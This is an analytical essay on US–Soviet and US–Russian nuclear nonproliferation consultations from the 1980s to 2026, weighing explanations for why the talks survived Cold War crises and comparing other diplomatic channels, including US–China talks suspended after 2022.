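Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the consultations again at their Washington summit in December 1987. In June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush issued a joint statement on nonproliferation. Neither the 1987 endorsement nor the 1990 statement gives the date of a round. According to Potter's 2009 essay, the six-monthly meetings ran until the late 1980s, so they seem to have become less regular when relations were better than at any time since 1945. If he is right, no crisis ended the practice. Officials were by then meeting constantly about missiles, Germany and much else, and may have had less need for separate nonproliferation talks, though only the timing supports this.

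### A different kind of cooperation

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In *Structure amid change*, Budjeryn (2026) argues that the NPT's categories of nuclear and non-nuclear states limited what the new governments could plausibly claim. Russia alone inherited the Soviet Union's nuclear status.

American and Russian officials then began working together on a much larger scale than in the 1980s. From 1991 to 2014 the two countries cooperated to protect Russian nuclear weapons and material from theft, partly through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Russia also diluted uranium from dismantled warheads and sold it as fuel for American power stations. In 1991 Bush cut American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty and invited Moscow to do the same, which Gorbachev and his successor, Boris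 Yeltsin, both did. Bidgood and Potter judge that these cuts produced more disarmament than earlier negotiated agreements had, but the cuts were not binding, and Russia later resumed some of the deployments.

In the consultations, the United States and the Soviet Union had discussed other countries' nuclear programmes as equals. In the 1990s the main danger was Russia's own stockpile, and the United States was paying to secure it. American officials tended to treat Russia as a recipient of aid, especially in the early years. Once the Russian economy had recovered and the sites were safer, Moscow had less reason to accept American help at some of its most sensitive installations.

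### Dating the decline

Bidgood and Potter trace the erosion of arms control back at least to 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. They note that other analysts start with the 1997 decision to expand NATO or the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. These are reasonable dates for the decline in the wider relationship, but cooperation on nonproliferation lasted longer. In 2010, the NPT's members agreed on an action plan, and Russia voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1929, which tightened restrictions on Iran.

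Hanna Notte studied that vote for a chapter in Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era*. Iran had ignored American diplomatic overtures and failed to disclose possible military work, and Russia feared that this might lead to war. Moscow also hoped for better relations with Washington after Barack Obama's election. Neither government admitted to linking the vote to those relations, but it depended partly on them, so cooperation could also suffer when relations got worse.

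Three conflicts show how the protection weakened.

| Conflict | What stopped | Who stopped it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2008 | Approval of a civil nuclear agreement | Washington | Nuclear security work in Russia; return of uranium to Russia |
| Crimea, 2014 | Nuclear energy cooperation | Washington | Talks on Iran; return of uranium to Russia |
| Crimea, 2014 | Nearly all nuclear security work | Moscow | As above |
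| Ukraine, 2022 | Talks on strategic stability | Washington | Talks among the five NPT nuclear powers |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Participation in New START (from 2023) | Moscow | As above |

The damage from Georgia was temporary. President George W. Bush withdrew the civil nuclear agreement from Congress in September 2008, but Obama resubmitted it, and it came into force in January 2011. In 2009 the two governments also set up a presidential commission with working groups on nuclear energy, nuclear security and arms control.

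Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 did lasting harm to nuclear cooperation. Washington suspended the commission and cut off nuclear energy cooperation, while Moscow ended nearly all the joint work on nuclear security. American sanctions in the early 1980s had spared most nuclear talks, but after 2014 both governments used nuclear cooperation itself to penalise each other. In October 2016 Vladimir Putin suspended an agreement on disposing of weapons plutonium. His conditions for resuming it included an end to American sanctions and a reduction of American forces in eastern NATO countries. None of the telegrams from the early 1980s contain this kind of explicit linkage.

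Cooperation on a third state, Iran, lasted longer. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, although Russia still supported it. That decision came from American policy on Iran and had little to do with Ukraine.

In early 2021 Joe Biden and Putin extended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, recounts in Bidgood and Potter's book that the two governments also announced that they intended to isolate arms control from their other disputes. They held three rounds of talks on strategic stability, or how to keep either side from gaining by striking first. Washington broke off the talks after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China,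 Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says Russia withdrew, but the association's account is more likely to be right because its magazine covered the talks at the time. The promised isolation had lasted about a year. Neither source mentions a separate nonproliferation channel that was still meeting regularly and that either government could have kept open.

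### Quarrels over the treaty

Potter and Bidgood saw the change as delegates to an NPT meeting in Geneva in April and May 2018. They describe in War on the Rocks how the heads of the American and Russian delegations repeatedly used their right of reply to attack each other. The two argued about chemical weapons in Syria and Salisbury, England, violations of arms treaties, and American nuclear weapons based in NATO countries. The Russian representative suggested that the United States had violated the NPT before the treaty existed, by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both governments disliked a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but this did little to bring them together.

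Public meetings encourage this sort of performance, and the two delegations may have been more civil in private. Still, in October 1985 Shevardnadze disagreed with Shultz about missile defence and testing without reopening the agreed text on nonproliferation, whereas by 2018 the two sides were bringing their other disputes into NPT meetings.

The treaty's review conferences failed three times in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a vote. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put forward the eight-page draft because he saw no consensus.

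The most serious dispute in 2026 was over the draft's statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) describes a deadlock over this one regional issue, although Viet said more than one section had caused difficulties.

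A failed conference is weak evidence about US–Russian relations. The 1980 conference also failed, mainly because the nuclear powers and the other members could not agree on disarmament, above all a test ban. Of the three recent failures, only the one in 2022 was over Russian conduct. Comparing 2026 with 1985 is more useful, because the 1985 conference also had to deal with attacks on an Iranian reactor. In 1985 Washington and Moscow wanted a declaration enough to accept criticism and give up a winnable vote. In 2026 the United States put its sentence on Iran ahead of an agreed document. That June, the Russian foreign ministry said the outcome was not a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026).

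### Bringing uranium back to Russia

One programme, to return Soviet-supplied reactor fuel to Russia, did outlast the break over Crimea. Most of the research reactors that the Soviet Union had supplied to other countries, including the Tajura reactor in Libya, ran on highly enriched uranium. In 1999 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began discussing how to return this fuel. The IAEA's director general wrote to 16 countries the following year, and 14 agreed to take part. Libya joined in 2004 and sent back unused fuel that March.

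To get American money, each participating country had to convert its reactor to low-enriched fuel, so that highly enriched uranium would not have to be removed again. The United States paid most of the costs outside Russia. Russia took the uranium and diluted it, and could then sell it as power-station fuel. The IAEA provided technical help and monitored the shipments.

Between August 2006 and September 2016, Poland sent Russia 706 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 11 shipments, according to Noah Mayhew's chapter in Bidgood and Potter's book. Road or rail shipments of spent fuel through Ukraine and Belarus were difficult to license, so much of the fuel went by air, or by ship to the Arctic port of Murmansk.

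The later shipments are better evidence than the ten-year extension of the programme, which Mayhew emphasizes. The two governments agreed the extension in December 2013, a month after the crisis in Ukraine began, when it still consisted mainly of protests in Kyiv. Russia did not seize Crimea until the following year. The US Department of Energy and Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency, ran the uranium programme, so the later shipments also show that Bidgood and Potter's statement is too broad when it says all work between the two bodies stopped after Crimea.

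American and Russian experts told Mayhew that the programme worked and served everyone's interests, so nobody had a reason to abandon it. He adds that it was too little known in Washington to be an obvious target. It also had a legal agreement and a joint commission that met every year, so officials did not have to negotiate each meeting from scratch, as they had with the consultations in 1982.

The nuclear security programme had many of these advantages too, including American money, and Moscow ended it anyway. The most important difference was probably that the uranium programme worked mostly in other countries and gave Russia something to sell, while the security programme brought Americans into Russian nuclear sites. The uranium programme also avoided the hardest cases. For example, the IAEA never asked North Korea to take part.

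Judged by results, this was a better channel than the consultations, because by 2021 the programme had removed all of the uranium from 12 countries. But it had a narrow task that both governments had already agreed on, and it gave them no forum for discussing Iran or export rules. Mayhew finished his study before the invasion of Ukraine, so he could not establish whether the shipments continued after it. The extended agreement was due to expire in 2024.

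### Reasons for the change

Potter and Bidgood point to the loss of institutions and people that had sustained the cooperation. In 1999, the United States abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where nonproliferation had strong advocates. The Cold War negotiators retired, and their successors had fewer chances to get to know each other. These losses help explain why cooperation was hard to restart, but not why it broke down in 2014. Joint work continued for 15 years after the agency closed, and the nuclear security programme ended despite the many new friendships it had created between Americans and Russians.

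Nonproliferation also became less of a priority. Bidgood and Potter found little sign that either government had come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as less dangerous, but each became more worried about the other's behaviour. Sokov suspects that the public and the elites in both countries had also lost their fear of nuclear war.

Russian commercial interests are a weaker explanation than they first appear. Russia now relies on nuclear exports for part of its economic growth, and Potter had feared that this kind of change would make Moscow less careful. But when Adam Stulberg and Jonathan Darsey compared American and Russian nuclear exports for Bidgood and Potter's book, they found that both countries were still largely careful and seemed to share an unspoken understanding about safeguards.

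Strategic interests did more damage. According to the Quincy Institute brief, Russia came to rely on weapons from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine, and then refused to press either country over its nuclear programme. The United States had been in a similar position with Pakistan during the Afghan war, but the US–Soviet consultations continued, at least intermittently. Needing a proliferator's help therefore does not have to end the talks. By 2022, though, the United States and Russia had lost most of the other contacts that might have kept the talks going.

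### Proposals for a revival

In 2018 Potter and Bidgood recommended a joint assessment of which countries might seek nuclear weapons, more technical work on verification, and new meetings for working-level officials. They were close to proposing that the consultations resume.

The Quincy Institute makes more ambitious proposals that include China. It calls for the United States to accept Putin's offer to extend New START for a year, improve its hotlines with Moscow and Beijing, and begin three-way talks on capping some types of weapon at equal numbers. It argues that cooperation is in Russia and China's own interest, because if they keep expanding their arsenals and shielding Iran and North Korea, American allies such as Japan and South Korea may want nuclear weapons of their own, close to Russian and Chinese territory.

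The brief also sets out the main objections. Sceptics in Washington think that Russia and China cannot be trusted to keep agreements. Others doubt that Moscow and Beijing would trust the United States, which abandoned the Iran agreement and a treaty on medium-range missiles and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American plans for missile defence are another obstacle. The brief argues that earlier agreements were also reached in tense periods and that imperfect compliance was better than no limits. This is a fair answer to the charge of cheating, but it is less convincing on Iran and North Korea, because Russia needs weapons from them now, while a South Korean or Japanese bomb is a distant possibility.

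The first proposal is already out of date. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Donald Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The other two main recommendations concern the three powers' own weapons and crises. Neither would by itself restore regular talks about third states, although the brief supports renewed cooperation on export controls and inspections.

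On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The promise takes up one sentence of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed existing talks in 1985, but the three presidents still have to create theirs. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five NPT nuclear powers have held talks since 2010 without achieving any concrete arms control.

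In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. But Russia wants Britain and France included if China takes part, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Трамп выступил за трехсторонние переговоры с РФ и КНР по вооружениям* (2026).

Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had already said in June that a full bilateral dialogue on strategic stability would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026) reported. The day after the Shenzhen summit, he said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, though the leaders' discussions might bring a detailed examination of the subject closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

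## Why the talks survived the early 1980s

Shared interest alone cannot explain why the talks survived. The United States and the Soviet Union seem to have resumed meeting after the lapse of 1981–82. In 2026 the United States and Russia had much the same reasons to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, but they no longer met regularly to discuss it.

The talks may have survived for three other reasons. A few officials and agencies may have kept them going, or years of dealing with each other may have changed what the two governments believed. The talks may also have demanded so little of either government that nobody bothered to cancel them. These explanations overlap, but they differ on which other US–Soviet channels should have survived the same years.

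### A common interest against third states

Potter wrote in 2009 that the cooperation rested on "very sober calculations about shared interests". The most developed version of this idea is collusion theory, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015).

They start from two familiar views of the NPT. Some scholars see it as a grand bargain that most countries willingly accepted. Others see it as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unequal treaty on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman combine the two in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how each government's best choice depends on what the others do. In outline, their argument has five steps:

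1. Most countries would rather do without nuclear weapons than live in a world full of nuclear powers. They will hold back if they expect others to hold back too.
2. A few countries want the bomb whatever the others do. If nobody stops them, their neighbours have less reason for restraint.
3. The superpowers can stop these few, by coercion if necessary. This is expensive, and they can afford it only because most countries comply willingly.
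4. Neither superpower wants to do this alone. It would bear the whole cost, and the other could exploit its efforts.
5. The two therefore need an understanding. They became willing to pay for one in the 1960s, after France and China had acquired the bomb and become more difficult allies.

Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached the understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

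To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join the NPT or comply with it. If the theory is right, both superpowers should have pressed reluctant states to join and responded to suspicious nuclear work, and neither should have helped or reassured a country seeking the bomb. They found support for these predictions and also concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation.

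The data set covers the superpowers' reactions to third states, and each could have pressed the same country for its own reasons without discussing it with the other. But Coe and Vaynman's theory does suggest why they would want to talk. Each needed to know that the other was not shielding a client state, and a regular meeting gave them a simple way to ask. The American requests of December 1981, which mostly concerned Libya, Cuba and India, fit this well. The theory fits the hardest cases less well. It implies joint pressure on them, but Washington went easy on Pakistan and Moscow on India.

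*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) contains four scholars' responses to the article. The sharpest criticism came from Leopoldo Nuti, a historian at Roma Tre University, who thinks the theory is wrong about the cause. He argues that once the Soviet Union could threaten the United States as seriously as the United States threatened it, both needed to avoid a war, which meant settling matters in Europe and keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. He thinks the joint stand against proliferation resulted partly from this larger change.

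Nuti also disputes some of the cases. Italy fought the NPT hard and ratified it only in 1975, yet Coe and Vaynman class it as an early supporter that needed only some diplomatic attention. They also maintain that neither superpower interfered with the nuclear status of countries in the other's bloc, but Nuti replies that the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow. He questions their assumption that only the superpowers could stop a determined state, since Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Coe and Vaynman did not reply in the forum.

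One misclassified country does not invalidate a data set. Romania is more troubling, because it is an example of the exploitation that collusion should have prevented. The Soviet record on India raises a similar doubt. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai in which a Soviet diplomat said that the NPT was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The remark dates from the late 1960s, and Moscow later took South Asia more seriously. But it suggests that Soviet interest in stopping third states from getting the bomb depended heavily on the state.

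Nuti's argument about why the two governments first backed the NPT matters for the 1980s, although by 1980 both had backed it for more than a decade. If they cooperated because they feared war, channels for preventing accidents and misunderstandings should have been at least as well protected as the consultations, even though those channels had nothing to do with third states.

Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, is more pessimistic about cooperation between rivals. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she argues that countries get the bomb largely by playing nuclear suppliers off against each other. A buyer that invites four of ten possible suppliers to compete can choose from 210 groups. The great powers can restrict the market, but they become less effective as their rivalry intensifies.

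She counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974 and only two between 1975 and 1990, and she thinks better superpower relations made it easier to restrict proliferation in the second period. That period combines détente, the crises of the early 1980s and the Gorbachev years, so her count cannot show what happened when the rivalry got worse again. Still, her argument fits American policy on Pakistan better than collusion theory does. Officials may well keep meeting while the rivalry between their governments makes the meetings less useful.

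Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, worked out what it would take to bring a reluctant country into the treaty. Suppose that arming while its rival does not would give a country an advantage worth *z*, and that building the bomb would cost *c*. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. The country will prefer to join and comply if

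*a + d ≥ z − c*,

that is, if the reward and the penalty together are worth at least as much as the net gain from arming. A country with little to gain will join on the treaty's standard terms. Others need a special deal. South Korea, for example, gave up a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country. For a few countries the price is too high, and the nuclear powers leave them out and may punish them.

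Verdier's model explains the agenda of the consultations, much of which was about whom to press and by what means. But he assumes that the nuclear powers act as a single player and leaves out how they coordinate. The consultations were one way they tried to do that, so his model cannot explain why the consultations continued.

### Officials and agencies

In War on the Rocks, Potter and Bidgood give much of the credit to the people involved and to agencies that argued for nonproliferation inside their own governments. They think the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency helped Washington look beyond its narrower interests when it confronted South Africa over the Kalahari test site. They also describe how Roland Timerbaev and George Bunn spent time together outside work while negotiating the NPT, and agreed on the scope of IAEA inspections during a hike around Lake Geneva. Timerbaev believed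 that "deep mutual trust" had been the key to solving problems.

Informal conversations between negotiators did not always succeed. In July 1982 Paul Nitze, the American negotiator on medium-range missiles, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise while walking in the mountains near Geneva. Both governments rejected it. The two men evidently trusted each other enough to take a serious risk, but that was not enough because the subject mattered too much to their superiors.

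Bunn and Timerbaev's friendship is also the wrong evidence for the early 1980s, because it dates from the 1960s and Bunn had long since left the government. The arms control agency had become less central too, since State Department officials had taken over leadership of the talks from its director, Warnke.

The timing of the lapse is better evidence. If the channel depended on particular people, it should have weakened when they left, and this is roughly what happened. Gerard Smith left office with Carter in January 1981, and Kennedy was still awaiting confirmation at the end of 1982. On the Soviet side, Andranik Petrosyants had run the atomic energy committee since 1962, and Timerbaev was still working on the NPT. The Soviets, who still had their experienced officials, complained about the Americans' silence.

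So officials probably had a large influence on when the talks took place. The evidence that they protected the talks from politicians is much weaker, because no known document shows a politician trying to cancel the talks.

### What each side had learned

Joseph Nye thought the talks survived because the two governments' beliefs had changed. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), he accepted that no general set of rules governed the superpowers' rivalry, but thought that limited sets of rules constrained them on particular subjects. He compared five such subjects: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, proliferation, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces. He found different degrees of learning in each. Learning helped to create rules, and working under those rules led to more learning.

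Nye drew on research into how organisations learn, including work by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. They used "single-loop learning" for changing one's methods to reach the same goal, and "double-loop learning" for reconsidering the goal itself. Tightening export lists after India's test is an example of single-loop learning, while a government that comes to see a friendly country's bomb as a danger, having once seen it as an advantage, has gone through double-loop learning.

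Potter wrote that the superpowers learned the value of cooperation "the hard way", having both contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons and come close to using them. Moscow had helped China towards a bomb before the two countries fell out, and Washington had spread civil nuclear technology widely in the 1950s. Sergey Kislyak, then a junior Soviet diplomat at the United Nations and later Russia's ambassador in Washington, wrote in a 1985 book co-edited by Potter that there was "no alternative to the NPT". He supported full-scope safeguards and strict export rules. That August, around the opening of the NPT review conference, Gorbachev praised the nonproliferation regime as an "effective instrument of peace".

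Both men were addressing foreign readers when Moscow wanted credit for supporting the treaty, so their words are weak evidence of what Soviet officials privately believed. Soviet policy had changed little since the mid-1970s, which is stronger evidence, but a government that had always thought proliferation dangerous would have acted the same way.

The American case is easier to examine because the leadership changed. As a candidate in January 1980, Reagan said he didn't think stopping other countries from getting the bomb was "any of our business". Eighteen months later his administration issued a policy committing itself to that goal. If the United States had learned something in the 1970s, its diplomats and specialists had retained the lesson more than its politicians had, and the incoming president had to learn it from them. In practice, this makes learning very hard to distinguish from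 the influence of institutions.

Potter did not think the lesson was permanent. He warned in 1985 that Moscow might change course if its leaders decided proliferation was inevitable, and he thought the crucial influence would be whether Western suppliers set a good example. Because the Soviet belief depended so much on Western behaviour, it was close to a calculation of interest.

### Talks that cost very little

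The consultations were quiet and mostly technical, and they often took place where officials were already travelling for other reasons. They put no limits on either country's own weapons. According to Bidgood and Potter, the officials involved were at the level of an assistant secretary of state or deputy foreign minister, senior enough to speak for their governments but seldom in the newspapers. A president who wanted to look firm by cancelling a meeting would first have had to reveal that it existed.

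Bidgood and Potter also found that the two governments usually agreed more easily on purely technical matters. It was simpler for each to adopt strict export rules of its own than to mount a joint diplomatic campaign against a particular country.

McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, provides some independent support. He compared three earlier attempts at nuclear cooperation, deliberately including failures:

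- In July 1955 Dwight Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft be free to fly over each other's territory to check for war preparations. Moscow turned him down two weeks later.
- In 1958 the two countries stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.
- Between 1964 and 1966 they agreed on what the NPT would allow NATO to do with American nuclear weapons in Europe. This opened the way to the treaty.

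McDonnell concluded that cooperation lasts longer when neither side thinks the other is gaining an advantage, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. He cited nonproliferation as a good example of a subject on which neither superpower stood to gain much over the other. He also advised officials to avoid negotiating in public, involve few countries, and keep the subject separate from other disputes. The consultations fit this advice almost exactly, and because they produced no commitments, neither side had any to break.

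But with only three cases, McDonnell cannot show which of the three conditions mattered most. Of these cases, only the testing pause resembles a channel under political strain. It survived the crisis after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, but ended a few weeks after the Berlin Wall went up.

### Which other channels survived

The crises of the early 1980s strained every channel between the two governments, so comparing those channels offers a rough test of why the consultations survived. If they survived because they demanded little of either government, other quiet, undemanding channels should also have continued, while conspicuous ones should have suffered.

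Several US–Soviet talks did continue, including those between the two navies. In 1972 the navies had agreed on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from harassing each other, and their officers met every year to review incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, martial law in Poland and the shooting down of the Korean airliner. In a 1985 article that Nye cites, Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control". A crisis could still disrupt the meetings, and the two sides delayed the 1985 one after a Soviet sentry killed Major Nicholson in East Germany.

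The Standing Consultative Commission, created under the first SALT agreements, handled complaints about compliance. It met in private in Geneva, normally twice a year, and kept meeting after the missile talks stopped. Reagan publicly accused Moscow of violating arms agreements in January 1984, but both governments kept sending delegations. Talks on improving the hotline between the two capitals opened in August 1983, weeks before the loss of the airliner. They continued after the Soviet walkout that November, and in July 1984 the two sides agreed to add equipment for sending maps and documents.

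Other links did not last. When Poland declared martial law, Reagan suspended flights to the United States by the Soviet airline Aeroflot, which did not return until 1986. He also refused to renew agreements on energy and on science and technology. Negotiations on a complete test ban had stopped in 1980, and in 1982 he decided not to resume them.

| Channel | What happened | Mainly technical | About own forces | Conspicuous |
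|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval incidents meetings | Continued; a delay in 1985 | Yes | Yes | No |
| SALT compliance commission | Continued | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hotline talks | Continued; agreement in July 1984 | Yes | No | No |
| Nonproliferation consultations | Lapsed, then revived; 1984 round unconfirmed | Partly | No | No |
| Missile talks | Moscow walked out in November 1983 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
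| Test-ban talks | Stopped in 1980; Reagan declined to resume them | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet airline flights to the United States | Washington suspended them in December 1981 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy and science agreements | Washington let them expire in 1982 | Yes | No | No |

Being technical was clearly not enough. Aviation and energy were at least as technical as safeguards, and Washington cut both.

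A channel also didn't have to avoid the two countries' own weapons to survive. The compliance commission dealt only with those weapons, and it survived. The missile talks outlasted martial law in Poland and the loss of the airliner. Moscow finally walked out over the missiles under discussion, so the walkout is weak evidence on whether such talks can withstand a crisis over something else.

A common interest against third states doesn't distinguish the talks that survived from those that didn't, either. Of those that survived, only the nonproliferation consultations were about other countries. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that US–Soviet arms control was partly a way of containing challenges to the two superpowers' dominance. If so, the missile talks served that interest too, but they still broke down. The survival of the naval and hotline channels fits better with Nuti's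 view that the two governments most feared stumbling into a war.

Differences in publicity explain the pattern better. Nearly all the channels that continued drew little attention, while most of those that stopped were conspicuous. The best comparison comes from the autumn of 1982, when the Americans walked out of the IAEA's general conference after losing a vote over Israel, then five weeks later proposed private talks with the Soviets on an agenda that included the agency's inspections. The subject and many of the officials were the same, but the defeat was public and hardly anyone knew about the consultations. The episode shows that Washington could leave a forum it needed when a dispute was public enough. It doesn't prove that secrecy made the difference, because it is a single case and the walkout was a protest against the conference as a whole.

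The energy and science agreements are an exception, because they ended even though few Americans would have noticed if they had continued. Washington thought it had less to lose by ending them than by ending the other quiet channels. American officials saw the agreements mainly as a benefit to the Soviet Union, which wanted Western technology. The naval meetings protected American sailors, the compliance commission let Washington press its complaints, the hotline would help both sides in a crisis, and the consultations let the Americans put their requests to Moscow.

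The agreements also had expiry dates, so Reagan could end them by doing nothing, whereas stopping the naval meetings would have meant breaking an established routine. The consultations could more easily end through inaction than the naval meetings could, as their lapse in 1981 had shown.

The groups therefore differ most clearly in whether the government looking for something to cancel would have hurt itself by doing so. Reagan lifted the grain embargo for the sake of American farmers, which fits this pattern. This argument risks being circular if it assumes that a channel was useful because nobody cut it. The telegrams provide separate evidence for Washington, because before Poland declared martial law, US officials wrote down what they wanted from the consultations. Similar evidence from Moscow is mostly missing.

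### Did the talks survive because they did not matter?

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still argue that the talks may have lasted because so little depended on them. The two governments agreed about safeguards before they met, and neither gave up anything important over India, Pakistan or Israel, so they had little reason to disrupt the talks.

Neither government used the consultations to demand something the other would have found very painful, such as an American threat to end aid to Pakistan. If officials had tried to strike that kind of bargain in the meetings, generals and regional diplomats would have taken an interest, and the talks might have become as vulnerable as the missile negotiations.

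Both governments seem to have thought the talks were worthwhile, since busy officials do not usually put effort into meetings they consider pointless. The Soviets complained about American silence in 1981, and the Americans took some trouble over their proposal of October 1982.

The sceptic also objects that historians tend to choose cases in which the superpowers cooperated. *Once and Future Partners*, edited by Potter and Bidgood, covers cooperation on the NPT, export controls, IAEA safeguards and peaceful nuclear explosions. Its nearest thing to a failure is the abandoned draft ban on radiological weapons, which it also treats as a case of cooperation. Their 2021 collection likewise examines seven successes.

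Studying only successes makes it hard to identify causes. If the negotiators trusted each other in every success, trust may look decisive even though it was also present in some failures, as with Nitze and Kvitsinsky. A book about successes also cannot show how often cooperation failed.

Bidgood and Potter themselves complain that most forecasts about US–Russian cooperation "selectively cite past episodes" and ignore the ones that do not fit. They single out Stulberg and Darsey's study of nuclear exports as unusual because it makes a structured comparison. Its results also favoured cooperation, so examining the evidence more systematically does not always lead to more pessimistic conclusions. But the study covered what the two countries exported, and they could have remained careful about exports whether or not they held consultations.

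The same criticism applies, less strongly, to the comparison of channels above. It includes failures, but it covers only eight channels, and historians have written far more about the hotline than about others, such as cooperation on energy research. Adding a dozen obscure working groups could easily change the pattern.

### The best-supported explanation

The best-supported explanation is that the consultations survived because they took little effort to hold and attracted no attention, and because each government would have lost something by ending them. Shared interest made them worth having, but it does not explain why Washington kept them when it cut other things, since the two countries also had a shared interest in safe air travel and a stable arms race. The officials mattered most when the channel had to restart. Learning may underlie all of these factors, but nobody has found a way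 to observe it separately from the interests and institutions through which it worked.

The effect of confidentiality is also hard to separate from the effect of requiring few concessions, because most of the confidential channels required little of either government and nearly all the talks that required large concessions were public. The compliance commission comes closest to an exception, since it dealt privately with serious accusations about missiles and radars. Its survival suggests that confidentiality can protect a channel even when the subject is important. But the commission was applying limits that both countries had already accepted, and nobody expected its delegates to negotiate new ones.

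It is also possible that the consultations had no special protection and nobody ever seriously considered cancelling them. An internal American or Soviet memo proposing to cancel a round, and the reply to it, would show whether anyone had to defend the talks and on what grounds. Such a memo would most likely date from January 1982, September 1983 or the months after the Soviet walkout.

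## US–China talks on AI and the record of suspended channels, 2022 to December 2026

The US–China record is easier to interpret because China's foreign ministry has twice announced which talks with the United States it was stopping and why. Both times the reason was Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory.

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry cancelled three kinds of military meeting with the United States and suspended cooperation in five other areas.

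| Channel | What it covered | When contact resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talks | Contact between senior regional commanders | September 2024, by video |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Policy talks between defence officials | January 2024 |
| Military maritime safety meetings | Avoiding accidents between ships and aircraft | April 2024 |
| Climate talks | Emissions and climate diplomacy | November 2022 |
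| Counternarcotics | Mainly fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it | Agreed in November 2023; working group met in January 2024 |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Returning Chinese citizens from the United States | Deportation flights by mid-2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Evidence and requests between prosecutors | No clear date |
| Transnational crime | Police cooperation | No clear date |

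The two defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November, but Beijing kept the regular military meetings suspended for at least 17 months. They restarted only after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, to restore them.

The maritime safety meetings are the nearest equivalent to the US–Soviet naval meetings, which survived the early 1980s. The US–China meetings were quiet and technical, and they protected Chinese sailors as well as American ones, but China cancelled them over a visit unrelated to safety at sea.

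Washington also put off contacts. In February 2023 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. He went in June. That spring China turned down a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers in Singapore, after complaining about American sanctions on its minister, Li Shangfu.

The closest US–China counterpart to the US–Soviet consultations lasted one round. In November 2023 Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese foreign ministry in Washington to discuss arms control and nonproliferation. Their agenda was riskier than the Soviet one because the Americans also wanted to discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese ministry said it had stopped discussing a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The State Department replied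 that China was following Russia's lead in refusing arms control talks because of other disputes.

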